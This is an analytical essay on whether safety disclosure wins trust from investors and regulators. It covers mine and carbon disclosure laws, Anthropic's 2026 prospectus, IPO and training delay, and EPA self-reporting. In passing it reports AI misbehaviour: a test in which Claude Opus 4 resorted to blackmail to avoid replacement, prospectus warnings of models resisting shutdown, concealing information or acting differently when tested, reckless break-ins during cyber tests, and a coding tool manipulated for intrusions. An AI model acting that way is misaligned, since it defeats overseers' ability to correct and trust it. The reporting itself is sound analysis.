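The larger fall after a company's first report suggests that some investors had not known about the danger, or had not known that the company owned mines with such problems. A comparison with earlier years supports this. Share prices fell by an average of 0.70% in the five trading days after an order once the law was in place, but had barely moved before then, when only MSHA's website carried the news.

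Mutual funds also sold, cutting their holdings by 0.7% more in quarters when MSHA posted an order than in other quarters, and by a further 0.9% when the company also filed an 8-K. Funds that advertised socially responsible investing cut theirs by about 16% more than other funds, but they owned only 0.3% of the average company. Their extra selling therefore came to about 0.05% of the average company's shares, too little to explain the fall in price.

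Managers may have improved safety to protect the share price, out of shame, or because they paid more attention to the figures once they had to certify them every quarter. Christensen and colleagues couldn't separate these causes. They also couldn't say whether the law was worth its cost, because that would mean weighing injuries against lost production.

Disclosure made investors notice bad news they had overlooked, and companies then had less bad news to report, but it did not make investors trust these companies more. A regulator may care more about the reduction in bad news than about trust, but this is less encouraging for a developer hoping to be rewarded for openness.

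### British companies and their emissions

A second test comes from a 2013 British law that required companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. As with the mines, much of the information was already public. The European carbon market's register listed verified emissions from individual factories and power plants, but readers had to work out who owned each site and add up each company's total.

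*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared British companies with listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018 to measure the effect of Britain's disclosure mandate. It left out electricity producers, which had begun paying an extra British carbon charge in 2013. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

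More than two-thirds of these companies had already been reporting emissions voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects such data worldwide. No binding standard applied to their reports, and no outsider had to verify them. In a 2009 survey that Downar and colleagues cite, British fund managers said the lack of detailed rules and outside checks was an important obstacle to relying on voluntary emissions data. The law seems to have prompted emissions cuts that voluntary reporting had not.

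The 8% figure is less certain than the results for mines. It rests on only 24 British companies, all subject to whatever else changed in Britain at the time, including other environmental reporting introduced by the same law. The study covers only a company's direct emissions in Europe. A company that closed its own power plant and bought electricity instead would appear cleaner even if total emissions stayed the same. In a 2020 draft, Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14–18% and found a 9% rise in production costs, so the estimates depend a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

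Other studies also found that emissions fell under disclosure rules. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the British law cut emissions by about 16%, based partly on companies' own reported figures. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants reduced their emission rates by 7% under an American rule that makes large polluters report to a public database.

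In another version of their paper, Jouvenot and Krueger also find that after companies disclosed their emissions, share prices rose for those with low emissions for their industry and fell for those with high emissions. Investors responded to the figures that companies disclosed.

### What a legal duty adds

The laws on mines and emissions give clearer evidence than studies of voluntary disclosure because companies had to report their safety records, good or bad. But compulsory disclosure doesn't show whether a company is willing to be open.

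The difference cannot be attributed to the legal duty alone, because both laws also gathered scattered facts under the parent company's name and put them in a document that investors already read. Government inspectors had recorded the mine violations, and accredited outsiders had verified the emissions in the European register. A law that made AI developers publish their own unchecked assessments in any format they chose would have few of these advantages.

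Investors' behavior was more consistent. They seem to have rewarded social reports from companies with good records, sold shares in companies with dangerous mines, and bid up shares in companies with low emissions. In each case they responded to evidence about performance, not to openness alone. The results for computer security and timely financial news also show that even well-managed companies can lose money by disclosing, at least at first.

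The mine study suggests that facts buried in an AI developer's 200-page system card may have little effect on investors, even though they are public. Repeating the most important ones in a securities filing might increase that effect if every developer used the same format.

### Why AI developers are harder to study

Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13% fall in injuries because they had data on more than 10,000 mines. The AI Safety Index covers nine developers, some of which publish very little. With so few companies, a change of chief executive or one successful product could mask any effect of disclosure on the cost of capital. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, since a law on frontier AI would probably apply to nearly all the leading developers at once.

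When disasters are rare, it is even harder to tell whether disclosure works. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of three years without one is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If better disclosure halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise to 0.995³⁰, or about 86%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether disclosure had worked. Investors who judge developers by their accident records have the same difficulty.

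AI safety disclosure also has a short record. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the mine study drew on twelve years of data about an industry whose dangers were well known. Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have not yet caused any harm, so nobody can calculate how often they will. They add that AI systems change too quickly for past incidents to predict future ones well.

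Saeri and colleagues nevertheless see climate reporting as an example for AI disclosure to follow, because companies moved from inconsistent voluntary reports to a common framework and then to legal duties. The comparison fits the politics of disclosure better than the measurements. Greenhouse gases can all be measured in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Downar and colleagues describe them as an exception among social and environmental issues because they have this common unit. AI developers have no similar unit for the risk that a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon.

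Because disasters are rare, researchers could also count warning signs that are far more common, such as sandbox escapes, disabled filters and successful jailbreaks, much as the mine study counted violations as well as injuries. But AI developers mostly find and count these incidents themselves, whereas MSHA must inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, and its inspectors decide what counts as a violation.

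## How investors have responded to AI developers' safety disclosures

Investors could not buy listed shares in a company whose main business was developing frontier AI until Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. They bought its shares after seeing a prospectus with 93 pages of warnings. Eleven days later, they bid the shares up by 15.9% when the company delayed training a model for safety reasons. Neither event shows that investors trusted Anthropic more because of what it disclosed, although both could be read as rewards for openness or caution.

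### What Anthropic told investors about risk

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent a confidential draft of its S-1 to the SEC, and it made the filing public on October 26. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and ran to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, so length alone is weak evidence of candor.

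In a September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". It also admitted that models may notice they are being tested and act differently, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company adds that a serious accident at any AI developer could damage Anthropic's business through public anger and new rules, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

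### The same fault in the prospectus and the risk report

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its filters and monitoring systems might be circumvented, become outdated or be "inadvertently disabled", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company had already described such a failure in its August risk report. Its bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

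The risk report gave the fault's duration, its end date and the group of users affected, which someone with access to Anthropic's logs could check. A warning that filters might be disabled can't be proved wrong in this way, because it would be true of every developer in every year. An investor who read only that warning would not learn that the fault had already occurred or how long Anthropic took to notice it.

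A US federal appeals court held in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic would have a reasonable defense, because it had disclosed the filter failure two months before the prospectus. But that defense depends on investors reading a 186-page safety document as well as the filing, and the research on mine owners suggests that many investors don't look beyond the documents they normally use.

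The warning about blackmail shows a similar difference. In the prospectus, Anthropic presented blackmail as something future models might do and did not allege that Claude does it now, as IBTimes UK noted. But in May 2025 Anthropic had published a system card describing a test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. According to *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, testers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company, then let it read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Other researchers could check this disclosure by running the same scenario on the same model. The scenario was artificial, however, which gives Anthropic some grounds for treating real blackmail as a future danger.

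In its prospectus, Anthropic cited its models' recent break-ins during cybersecurity tests as an example of unintended behavior, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic also published a separate assessment of those incidents in September, which gave investors more information to judge the company by. The company explained that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet and concluded that the models had behaved recklessly.

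The prospectus was most specific about an attack by outsiders. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic described how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases. The victims and the security services could check much of that account. Investors learn less about management from it than from the filter failure, because even a well-run company can attract skilled attackers.

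### Did the prospectus understate the danger?

Some readers thought Anthropic had been too reassuring. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. He thought that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

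The first complaint gains some support from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, who publicly estimated in September that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing humans within the next decade. The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" gives no probability, so investors could take it to mean one in ten or one in a million. A company can't be expected to adopt every employee's estimate, but it could tell investors how widely its own experts disagree. IBTimes UK quotes the filing as acknowledging that people "within our organization" had raised such concerns, but that doesn't show the extent of their disagreement.

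Investors also had little information about what safety would cost them. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff, but Wang and Soni found no figure for safety spending in the draft. They noted that the company had published one elsewhere that month. Safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing during one week it sampled in July. Investors could not have calculated an annual cost from that figure because it covers only one week and leaves out salaries.

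Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, but that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. These statements are compatible because a company can expect a reward without knowing its size. But they mean that Anthropic itself offered no evidence that safety work or disclosure had lowered its cost of capital.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted limits to apply to the whole industry. But five weeks later, the company delayed its next model. If his reading was right, investors who relied on the prospectus had little warning of the delay, which was the most expensive safety decision Anthropic announced in its first weeks as a listed company.

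### Candor, promotion or legal caution

A warning that a product could endanger humanity also implies that the product is very powerful. An article on the website The State of AI argued that talk of existential risk had carried unusually little downside for Anthropic for five years and had helped to set its products apart. On this view, the warnings were promotion aimed at investors, who might conclude that a technology dangerous enough to end civilization must also be worth trillions. Donald Trump dismissed AI leaders' fears as "a hoax", and Chinese state media described Anthropic's warnings as a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

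According to the same article on The State of AI, warnings carry more weight in a prospectus because officers and directors sign it and banks put their names to the offering. Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. That risk makes it less plausible that the company's safety warnings are just advertising.

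But companies also list dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, whether or not they believe the dangers are real. Because Anthropic's employees were discussing catastrophic risk in public, lawyers would have advised the company to mention it even if its executives thought the idea absurd.

One way to separate candor from promotion is to ask whether a disclosure flatters the company. A warning that a model could take control of computer networks makes the model sound powerful, but Anthropic's August risk report made the company look careless by admitting that a filter had been left off for eleven months. Anthropic had already begun preparing to sell shares, so the admission came when it could have done the most damage. The case for candor is therefore stronger for the risk report than for the prospectus, whose best-known warnings concern the power of future models. Even so, the admission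 may have helped Anthropic legally, because disclosing a fault before selling shares is safer than letting buyers discover it afterwards.

### Two record share sales

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its marketed range of $70 to $78. The sale raised about $81.3 billion and was the largest on record, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it might still have to issue. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Investors and safety campaigners had read many of the same documents but reached different conclusions, perhaps because they were judging different things.

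The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. A first-day rise benefits those who bought at the offer price but not the company, which has already sold its shares. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares, according to *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (Ali, 2026). At the closing price, those shares would have brought in about $13.6 billion more. If greater trust lowers a developer's cost of capital, the benefit should appear in the offer price.

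Even the offer price is hard to interpret. The sale was a success compared with its marketed range but fell short of the $2 trillion valuation some investors had hoped for in September. In The Business Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails*, Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, warned against reading much into the first day's trading in either direction.

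SpaceX offers a tempting comparison because it owns xAI, one of the least transparent developers in the scoring studies. It had listed its shares five months earlier:

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Month of listing | November 2026 | June 2026 |
| Money raised, before extra shares sold to the banks | $81.3 billion | $75 billion |
| Approximate value at listing | $1.5 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
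| Risk factors in the main body of the prospectus | 80 of 261 pages (September draft) | 38 of 277 pages |
| Information-sharing grade on the AI Safety Index | B+ | D (for xAI) |
| Trading day on which shares fell below the offer price | 4th | 22nd |

Comparing Anthropic with SpaceX doesn't show whether disclosure helps or hurts a company with investors, because other differences between the two could explain the results. Anthropic raised more money, but SpaceX had a higher valuation and held its offer price for longer. The amounts raised and the valuations come from CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

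The companies differ in many other ways. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, which also includes rocket launches and satellite internet access. Anthropic listed during a sharp fall in technology shares, on a day when the S&P 500 dropped 2%. With only two companies to compare, each additional difference could by itself explain the $250 billion gap between their valuations, and no statistical method can determine which explanation is right. If Anthropic's openness had raised its value by 2%, or $30 billion, the effect would be impossible to detect within that gap.

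OpenAI may provide a third case, since lawyers were already working on its listing in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Its products are much more like Anthropic's. Researchers would still learn more by following one company as its disclosures changed, or by comparing many developers over several years.

Analysts' commentary around the sale suggests that they were more concerned with governance than with model safety. PitchBook (2026), a company that analyzes private investments, gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0 before the filing but thought the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, as it was waiting to learn whether the founders would control the company and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its role. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would pay less because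 Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a social mission. These analysts could learn from the filing who runs the company, and such facts can change a valuation even if nobody forms a view about model safety.

When Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price on November 24, The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* listed insider selling, cheaper rival models and a possible slowdown in building data centers as the main risks ahead. The 93 pages of risk factors had been public for a month by then. Investors may have accounted for the safety warnings in the price they paid, or they may have skipped them, and we can't tell which from the fall.

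### The training delay as an event study

On Monday, November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares closed that day at $106.45, up 15.9% from $91.88 on the previous trading day, according to the Associated Press in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

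The first step in an event study is to estimate the return that investors would have expected on an ordinary day:

E(*R*) = α + β × *R*ₘ

Here *R*ₘ is the return on the market that day, β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is the share's average return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus E(*R*).

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose 1.45% on November 30. The S&P 500 rose 0.6%, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/30/2026* (2026). If α is zero and β is 1, Anthropic's expected return was 1.45% and its abnormal return was 15.86 − 1.45, or 14.41 percentage points. A new AI company's shares might well move more than the market, but even with a β of 3, the abnormal return would be 11.5 points. The general rise in share prices therefore explains only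 a small part of Anthropic's gain.

The harder task is to decide how unusual 15.9% was for this share. Researchers normally estimate α and β from 100 or more earlier trading days. Anthropic had six:

| Date | Closing price | Change | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price | Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% |
| November 20 | About $88.90 | −8.5% | Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% |
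| November 23 | $87.65 | −1.4% | AI shares rallied when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive |
| November 24 | $81.91 | −6.5% | Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% |
| November 25 | $82.79 | +1.1% | Share prices swung sharply |
| November 27 | $91.88 | +11.0% | Nasdaq Composite rose 2.3% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% | Training delay announced, and Nasdaq Composite rose 1.4% |

The change on November 19 is no guide to normal trading, because Anthropic and its banks had set the starting price. The next five changes average −0.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 7.7 percentage points. A standard test for one new observation is:

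*t* = (15.86 + 0.88) / (7.7 × √(1 + 1/5)) ≈ 2.0

With only five earlier returns, *t* would have to exceed about 2.8 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Subtracting the Nasdaq's return from each day's return raises *t* to 2.6 at most. The rise on November 30 was large, but five days of volatile trading are too few to show that it fell outside the share's normal range.

Anthropic's shares rose 11% on November 27, the trading day before the company announced the delay. *Stock Market Today, Nov. 27* (finanzen.at, 2026) attributed the gain to a broad recovery in AI shares.

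### Other reasons for the rise on November 30

Even a significant result would not have identified the cause, because several other things happened at the same time. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from the German financial site aktiencheck.de, lists three. Investors were speculating that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and they were expecting an announcement about encryption. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day.

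When a share joins an index, funds that copy the index have to buy it, and many buy near the close. The timing of the rise partly supports this explanation. At 11:30 a.m. the shares stood at $99.73, up 8.5%, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026). Nearly half of the day's gain came after that, although Fortune had reported the delay an hour earlier. Traders usually react within minutes to important news about a heavily traded company, though investors might have needed longer to digest Amodei's 4,000-word essay.

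Index inclusion is a weaker explanation than it seems, however, because MSCI had announced the change more than a week before, so investors could have bought in advance. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

The encryption rumors are a bigger problem for the view that the rise was a reward for caution. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that people in the industry had been passing on claims over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the claims, and some experts thought they were overblown. Many people found the idea alarming, but an investor could have taken it as a sign of commercially valuable ability, in which case part of the rise was a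 response to the same capability that alarmed others.

Later that week, Anthropic published research revealing flaws in some of the newer encryption standards. CoinGape reported that Anthropic's shares rose nearly 9% during trading on December 3, as the company backed US government advice to move quickly to stronger encryption. Again, this was a single day with several pieces of news, but it fits the earlier point that investors and regulators can react in opposite ways to the same disclosure.

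Along with the delay, Amodei called for laws that would slow the whole industry and said Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Investors who expected Congress to act might have thought such laws would protect a leading developer from faster rivals. Others might have welcomed the chance to save money. Anthropic had made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice. Postponing a large training run could ease its shortage of computing power.

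*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another article on aktiencheck.de, adds that investors may expect regulators to treat a company more favourably if it puts safety before speed. Of the explanations for the rise, this is the most closely related to trust. The article concludes that outsiders can't tell which factor was decisive, and the figures support this. Anthropic's market value rose by around $190 billion in one day. If a tenth of the abnormal return came from greater trust, that trust was worth about $17 billion, but nobody would be able to detect it.

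A better study would need many more announcements. In the Dodd-Frank research, reports of dangerous mines moved share prices by an average of 0.41%. Researchers would need about 1,400 independent events to detect an effect of that size in shares as volatile as Anthropic's were in November, but only about 95 in shares whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Large listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft are therefore more promising subjects than Anthropic, although AI safety news has less influence on their share prices.

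### A delay is not a disclosure

Anthropic announced an action, which has different value as evidence than a disclosure alone. Publishing a system card requires a developer to give up little, but leaving a model untrained for six weeks gives rivals time to catch up. Amodei called the delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If investors did reward Anthropic on November 30, they may have been rewarding the delay and would have ignored an essay that only praised caution.

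The share price could have risen even if the delay cost Anthropic money, because a well-managed company can gain from a costly signal if investors value the reassurance at more than the signal cost. But the price would also have risen if investors thought that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, or that the new model would not have been ready anyway. In either case, they would have learned little about its managers. To tell these possibilities apart, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic had planned for November and December.

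They would also need to confirm that it had stopped. Customers can see when a company releases a model, but pretraining takes place months earlier on private or rented computers. METR's embedded staff can check this at Anthropic. Other outsiders have to rely on Amodei's word, backed by the legal risk that a listed company takes when its chief executive misleads shareholders. That risk is new for Anthropic, and it makes a public promise about training somewhat more believable than it would have been in October.

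### Lenders, insurers and shareholder votes

Lenders may be better judges of safety than shareholders because they have more reason to worry about what could go wrong. If a risky model succeeds, a shareholder can gain enormously, but a lender only gets back the loan with interest. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below the "investment grade" that many cautious funds require. Its lower-ranking debt was trading at a yield of around 8.5%.

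A credit rating is useful evidence here only alongside the rating agency's reasons. Anthropic's finances could easily explain a BB+ rating, even if the agency had no concerns about its models. Ali reports that the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and had earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. When the rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, Fortune linked this to the risks of heavy AI spending. Safety could still affect a rating indirectly, for example if a serious accident led to lawsuits or a ban on a profitable model.

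The worst dangers of AI may not affect the price of debt. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so an investor who fears extinction gains nothing by moving money from a reckless developer to a careful one. Bond yields can reflect the risk of lawsuits and bankruptcy, but they are a poor measure of whether lenders believe a company's claims about catastrophe.

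Insurers have a more direct reason to study a developer's controls, because they pay when the controls fail. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident, CBS News reported. Such a shortage of cover would limit how much developers could save through disclosure. Suppose an insurer is asked for $10 billion of cover and believes the yearly chance of a claim is between 0.01% and 1%. The expected yearly cost is between $1 million and $100 million. If the insurer charges for the highest estimate, credible evidence that the lowest is right could save the developer up to $99 million a year. A system card is unlikely to provide that evidence, since insurers usually rely on long records of past claims and AI has almost none.

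Shareholder votes are a clearer record of what investors want. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes cast at Apple supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for it. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43% that June. This is high support for proposals that managers oppose, and it shows that many large investors thought the companies were telling them too little.

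These votes measure demand for disclosure, however, and a shareholder may demand a report out of distrust. The votes don't show whether investors would have trusted Apple or Netflix more after reading the reports. The proposals also dealt mainly with jobs, discrimination and the use of creative work, and neither company was a leading developer of frontier models.

Public shareholders will have less influence at Anthropic. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. If 43% of the remaining votes supported a proposal for more safety disclosure, as at Netflix, and the founders opposed it, total support would be only about 21%. Anyone using a future vote at Anthropic to judge investors' opinions would have to exclude the founders' votes.

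## Regulators and self-reporting in other industries

A regulator's trust is easier to measure than an investor's, because agencies keep records of whom they inspect. US air pollution regulators inspected factories less often after the factories reported their own violations. Factories with clean records seem to have deserved the reduced scrutiny, but the evidence that other factories did is weaker. Some voluntary programs also gave companies regulatory relief in return for very little.

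### Why an agency might reward a confession

Agencies rarely have enough inspectors. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites Environmental Protection Agency figures that in 1999 about half of US states lacked the resources for the inspections they had committed to. If an agency can make 100 inspections a year among 1,000 factories, each factory has a 10% chance of a visit. If the agency stops visiting 200 factories that reliably police themselves, the chance for each of the others rises to 12.5% at no extra cost.

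Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* analyzes how to reward confessions without encouraging offenses. If a violation carries a fine of $100,000 and inspectors catch one violator in ten, a company that doesn't report its violation can expect to pay $10,000 on average. If the agency fines companies that confess about $10,000, the expected penalty for a violation stays the same, but the agency no longer has to find those companies, and they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

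The choice is harder when the company can repair the damage. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) modeled a factory that may have an accidental spill, which inspectors can't detect once the factory has cleaned it up. Suppose the cleanup costs $20,000 and a factory caught with an untreated spill pays $100,000 in all:

| What the factory does | Expected cost with a 10% chance of inspection | Expected cost with a 30% chance |
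|---|---|---|
| Ignores the spill | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Cleans it up and says nothing | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cleans it up and reports it, with no fine | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reports it and also gains $15,000 from fewer future inspections | $5,000 | $5,000 |

In this example, a factory with a 10% chance of being inspected ignores a spill. At 30%, it cleans up the spill but has no reason to report it, even if the agency waives the whole fine. Reporting becomes the cheapest choice only if the agency offers an extra reward, such as fewer inspections later.

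Rewarding self-reporting with fewer inspections can attract companies that are hiding violations. Avoiding an inspection might save a compliant factory $5,000 in staff time, but it would save $105,000 for a factory hiding a violation that carries a $100,000 fine. A company hiding a serious violation therefore has a strong motive to report a minor one, if the agency responds by not inspecting it.

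### The terms of EPA's Audit Policy

EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. It is a safe harbor for companies that find, report and fix their own violations of environmental law. To receive the full benefit, a company must meet the nine conditions that EPA lists:

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. No law or permit required the monitoring that revealed it.
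3. The company told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrected the violation and repaired any harm, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at the site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
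8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or consent agreement.
9. The company cooperated.

EPA's 21-day deadline starts running when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't extend it by leaving a report unread. Such a deadline would be demanding for an AI developer. Anthropic disclosed its filter failure in August 2026, about four months after the failure ended. If the company knew about the fault in April, a rule like EPA's would have required it to notify an authority by May.

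Civil penalties for environmental violations include one part that reflects the gravity of the violation and another that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule. EPA waives all of the gravity part for a company that meets all nine conditions, and 75% of it for a company that meets every condition except the first, but it can still collect the savings.

Suppose a factory saves $30,000 by skipping required waste tests, and the gravity penalty is $100,000. If an inspector finds out, the factory owes $130,000. If the factory reports itself, it owes $30,000 with full relief or $55,000 with partial relief. As Stafford points out, making the factory give up the savings removes the incentive to break a rule on purpose and confess later.

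EPA (2000) also stated that it would generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that met conditions two to nine, acted in good faith and adopted a systematic approach to preventing a repeat. The agency doesn't routinely ask for audit reports, which makes it less risky for companies to look for problems. It never promised fewer inspections. Stafford reports that when a commenter on an early version of the policy proposed such a promise, EPA replied that it was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles".

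EPA now handles the simplest self-reported violations through an online system. For certain violations of a law on reporting hazardous chemicals, the system automatically issues a notice that the company owes no penalty, provided the company's disclosure is accurate and complete. EPA has said it will spot-check these disclosures, according to the National Law Review.

### Companies mostly confess to small things

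Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they were more likely to involve reporting and less likely to involve emissions. Stafford, describing the same research, says that more than 90% of the disclosed violations in cases from 1994 to 1999 were reporting and record-keeping violations.

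The policy's terms may explain part of this. Because EPA can still collect whatever a company saved by breaking the rules, the discount is proportionally largest for violations that saved the company little, such as a missing form. A missing form can still matter if it conceals toxic emissions from the public. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suspected that some companies used small confessions as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract regulators from other problems.

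According to EPA guidance quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the agency between 1995 and 2020, and it refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. One refusal followed a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another followed an employee's death. The low number of refusals could mean that companies had few serious violations, or that they kept quiet about them because they expected no relief.

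An AI developer could use the same tactic by publishing dozens of minor model faults and leaving out a serious one. A regulator that judged developers by their number of disclosures would then think well of that developer.

### Inspections and accidents after a disclosure

Toffel and Short tested whether a disclosure under the Audit Policy was a reliable sign of good self-policing. They considered it a costly signal, because a company must pay for internal audits and risks drawing attention to its other problems. EPA staff gave them conflicting accounts of that risk. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a factory that reported itself, while another would be more suspicious, reasoning that a factory making one mistake was probably making others.

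The study covered 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed violations. The researchers matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They then compared how the two groups changed for up to five years after the disclosure. They measured environmental performance by counting "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks.

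| Facilities that disclosed | Change in yearly inspections | Change in yearly one-time releases |
|---|---|---|
| All | −17% | −20% |
| Clean record in the disclosure year and the two years before | −23% | −23% |
| At least one violation or enforcement action in that period | No detectable change | −7% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The 20% fall is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. Regulators therefore eased their scrutiny most at the facilities that improved most. The difference between facilities with clean and poor records is clear for inspections but borderline for releases (*p* = 0.06).

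In a later revision, also called *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that disclosers' compliance with regulations also improved, and concluded that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

As in the studies of investors, disclosure may not have caused the improvement, because better-run factories may disclose more. An inspector could still use disclosure to choose where to go next. A bigger concern is that factories report their own releases to the federal database, so a factory that expects fewer visits might report less carefully.

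Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American factories cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. An agency that skips a badly run factory gives up that reduction, so it matters whether the factory deserved its relief from inspections.

Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were also less likely to face an inspection later, but those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. This is less reassuring than the pattern in Toffel and Short's sample, where only facilities with good records benefited.

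The two results concern different laws, and Stafford followed enforcement for only two years. Stafford's result also has a simple explanation. Agencies already inspect facilities with good compliance records less often, so self-reporting can't reduce those inspections much, but it might take a facility with a poor record off the list of targets. Stafford concluded that facilities may be able to disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement. Neither study shows that regulators everywhere can distinguish honest disclosures from strategic ones.

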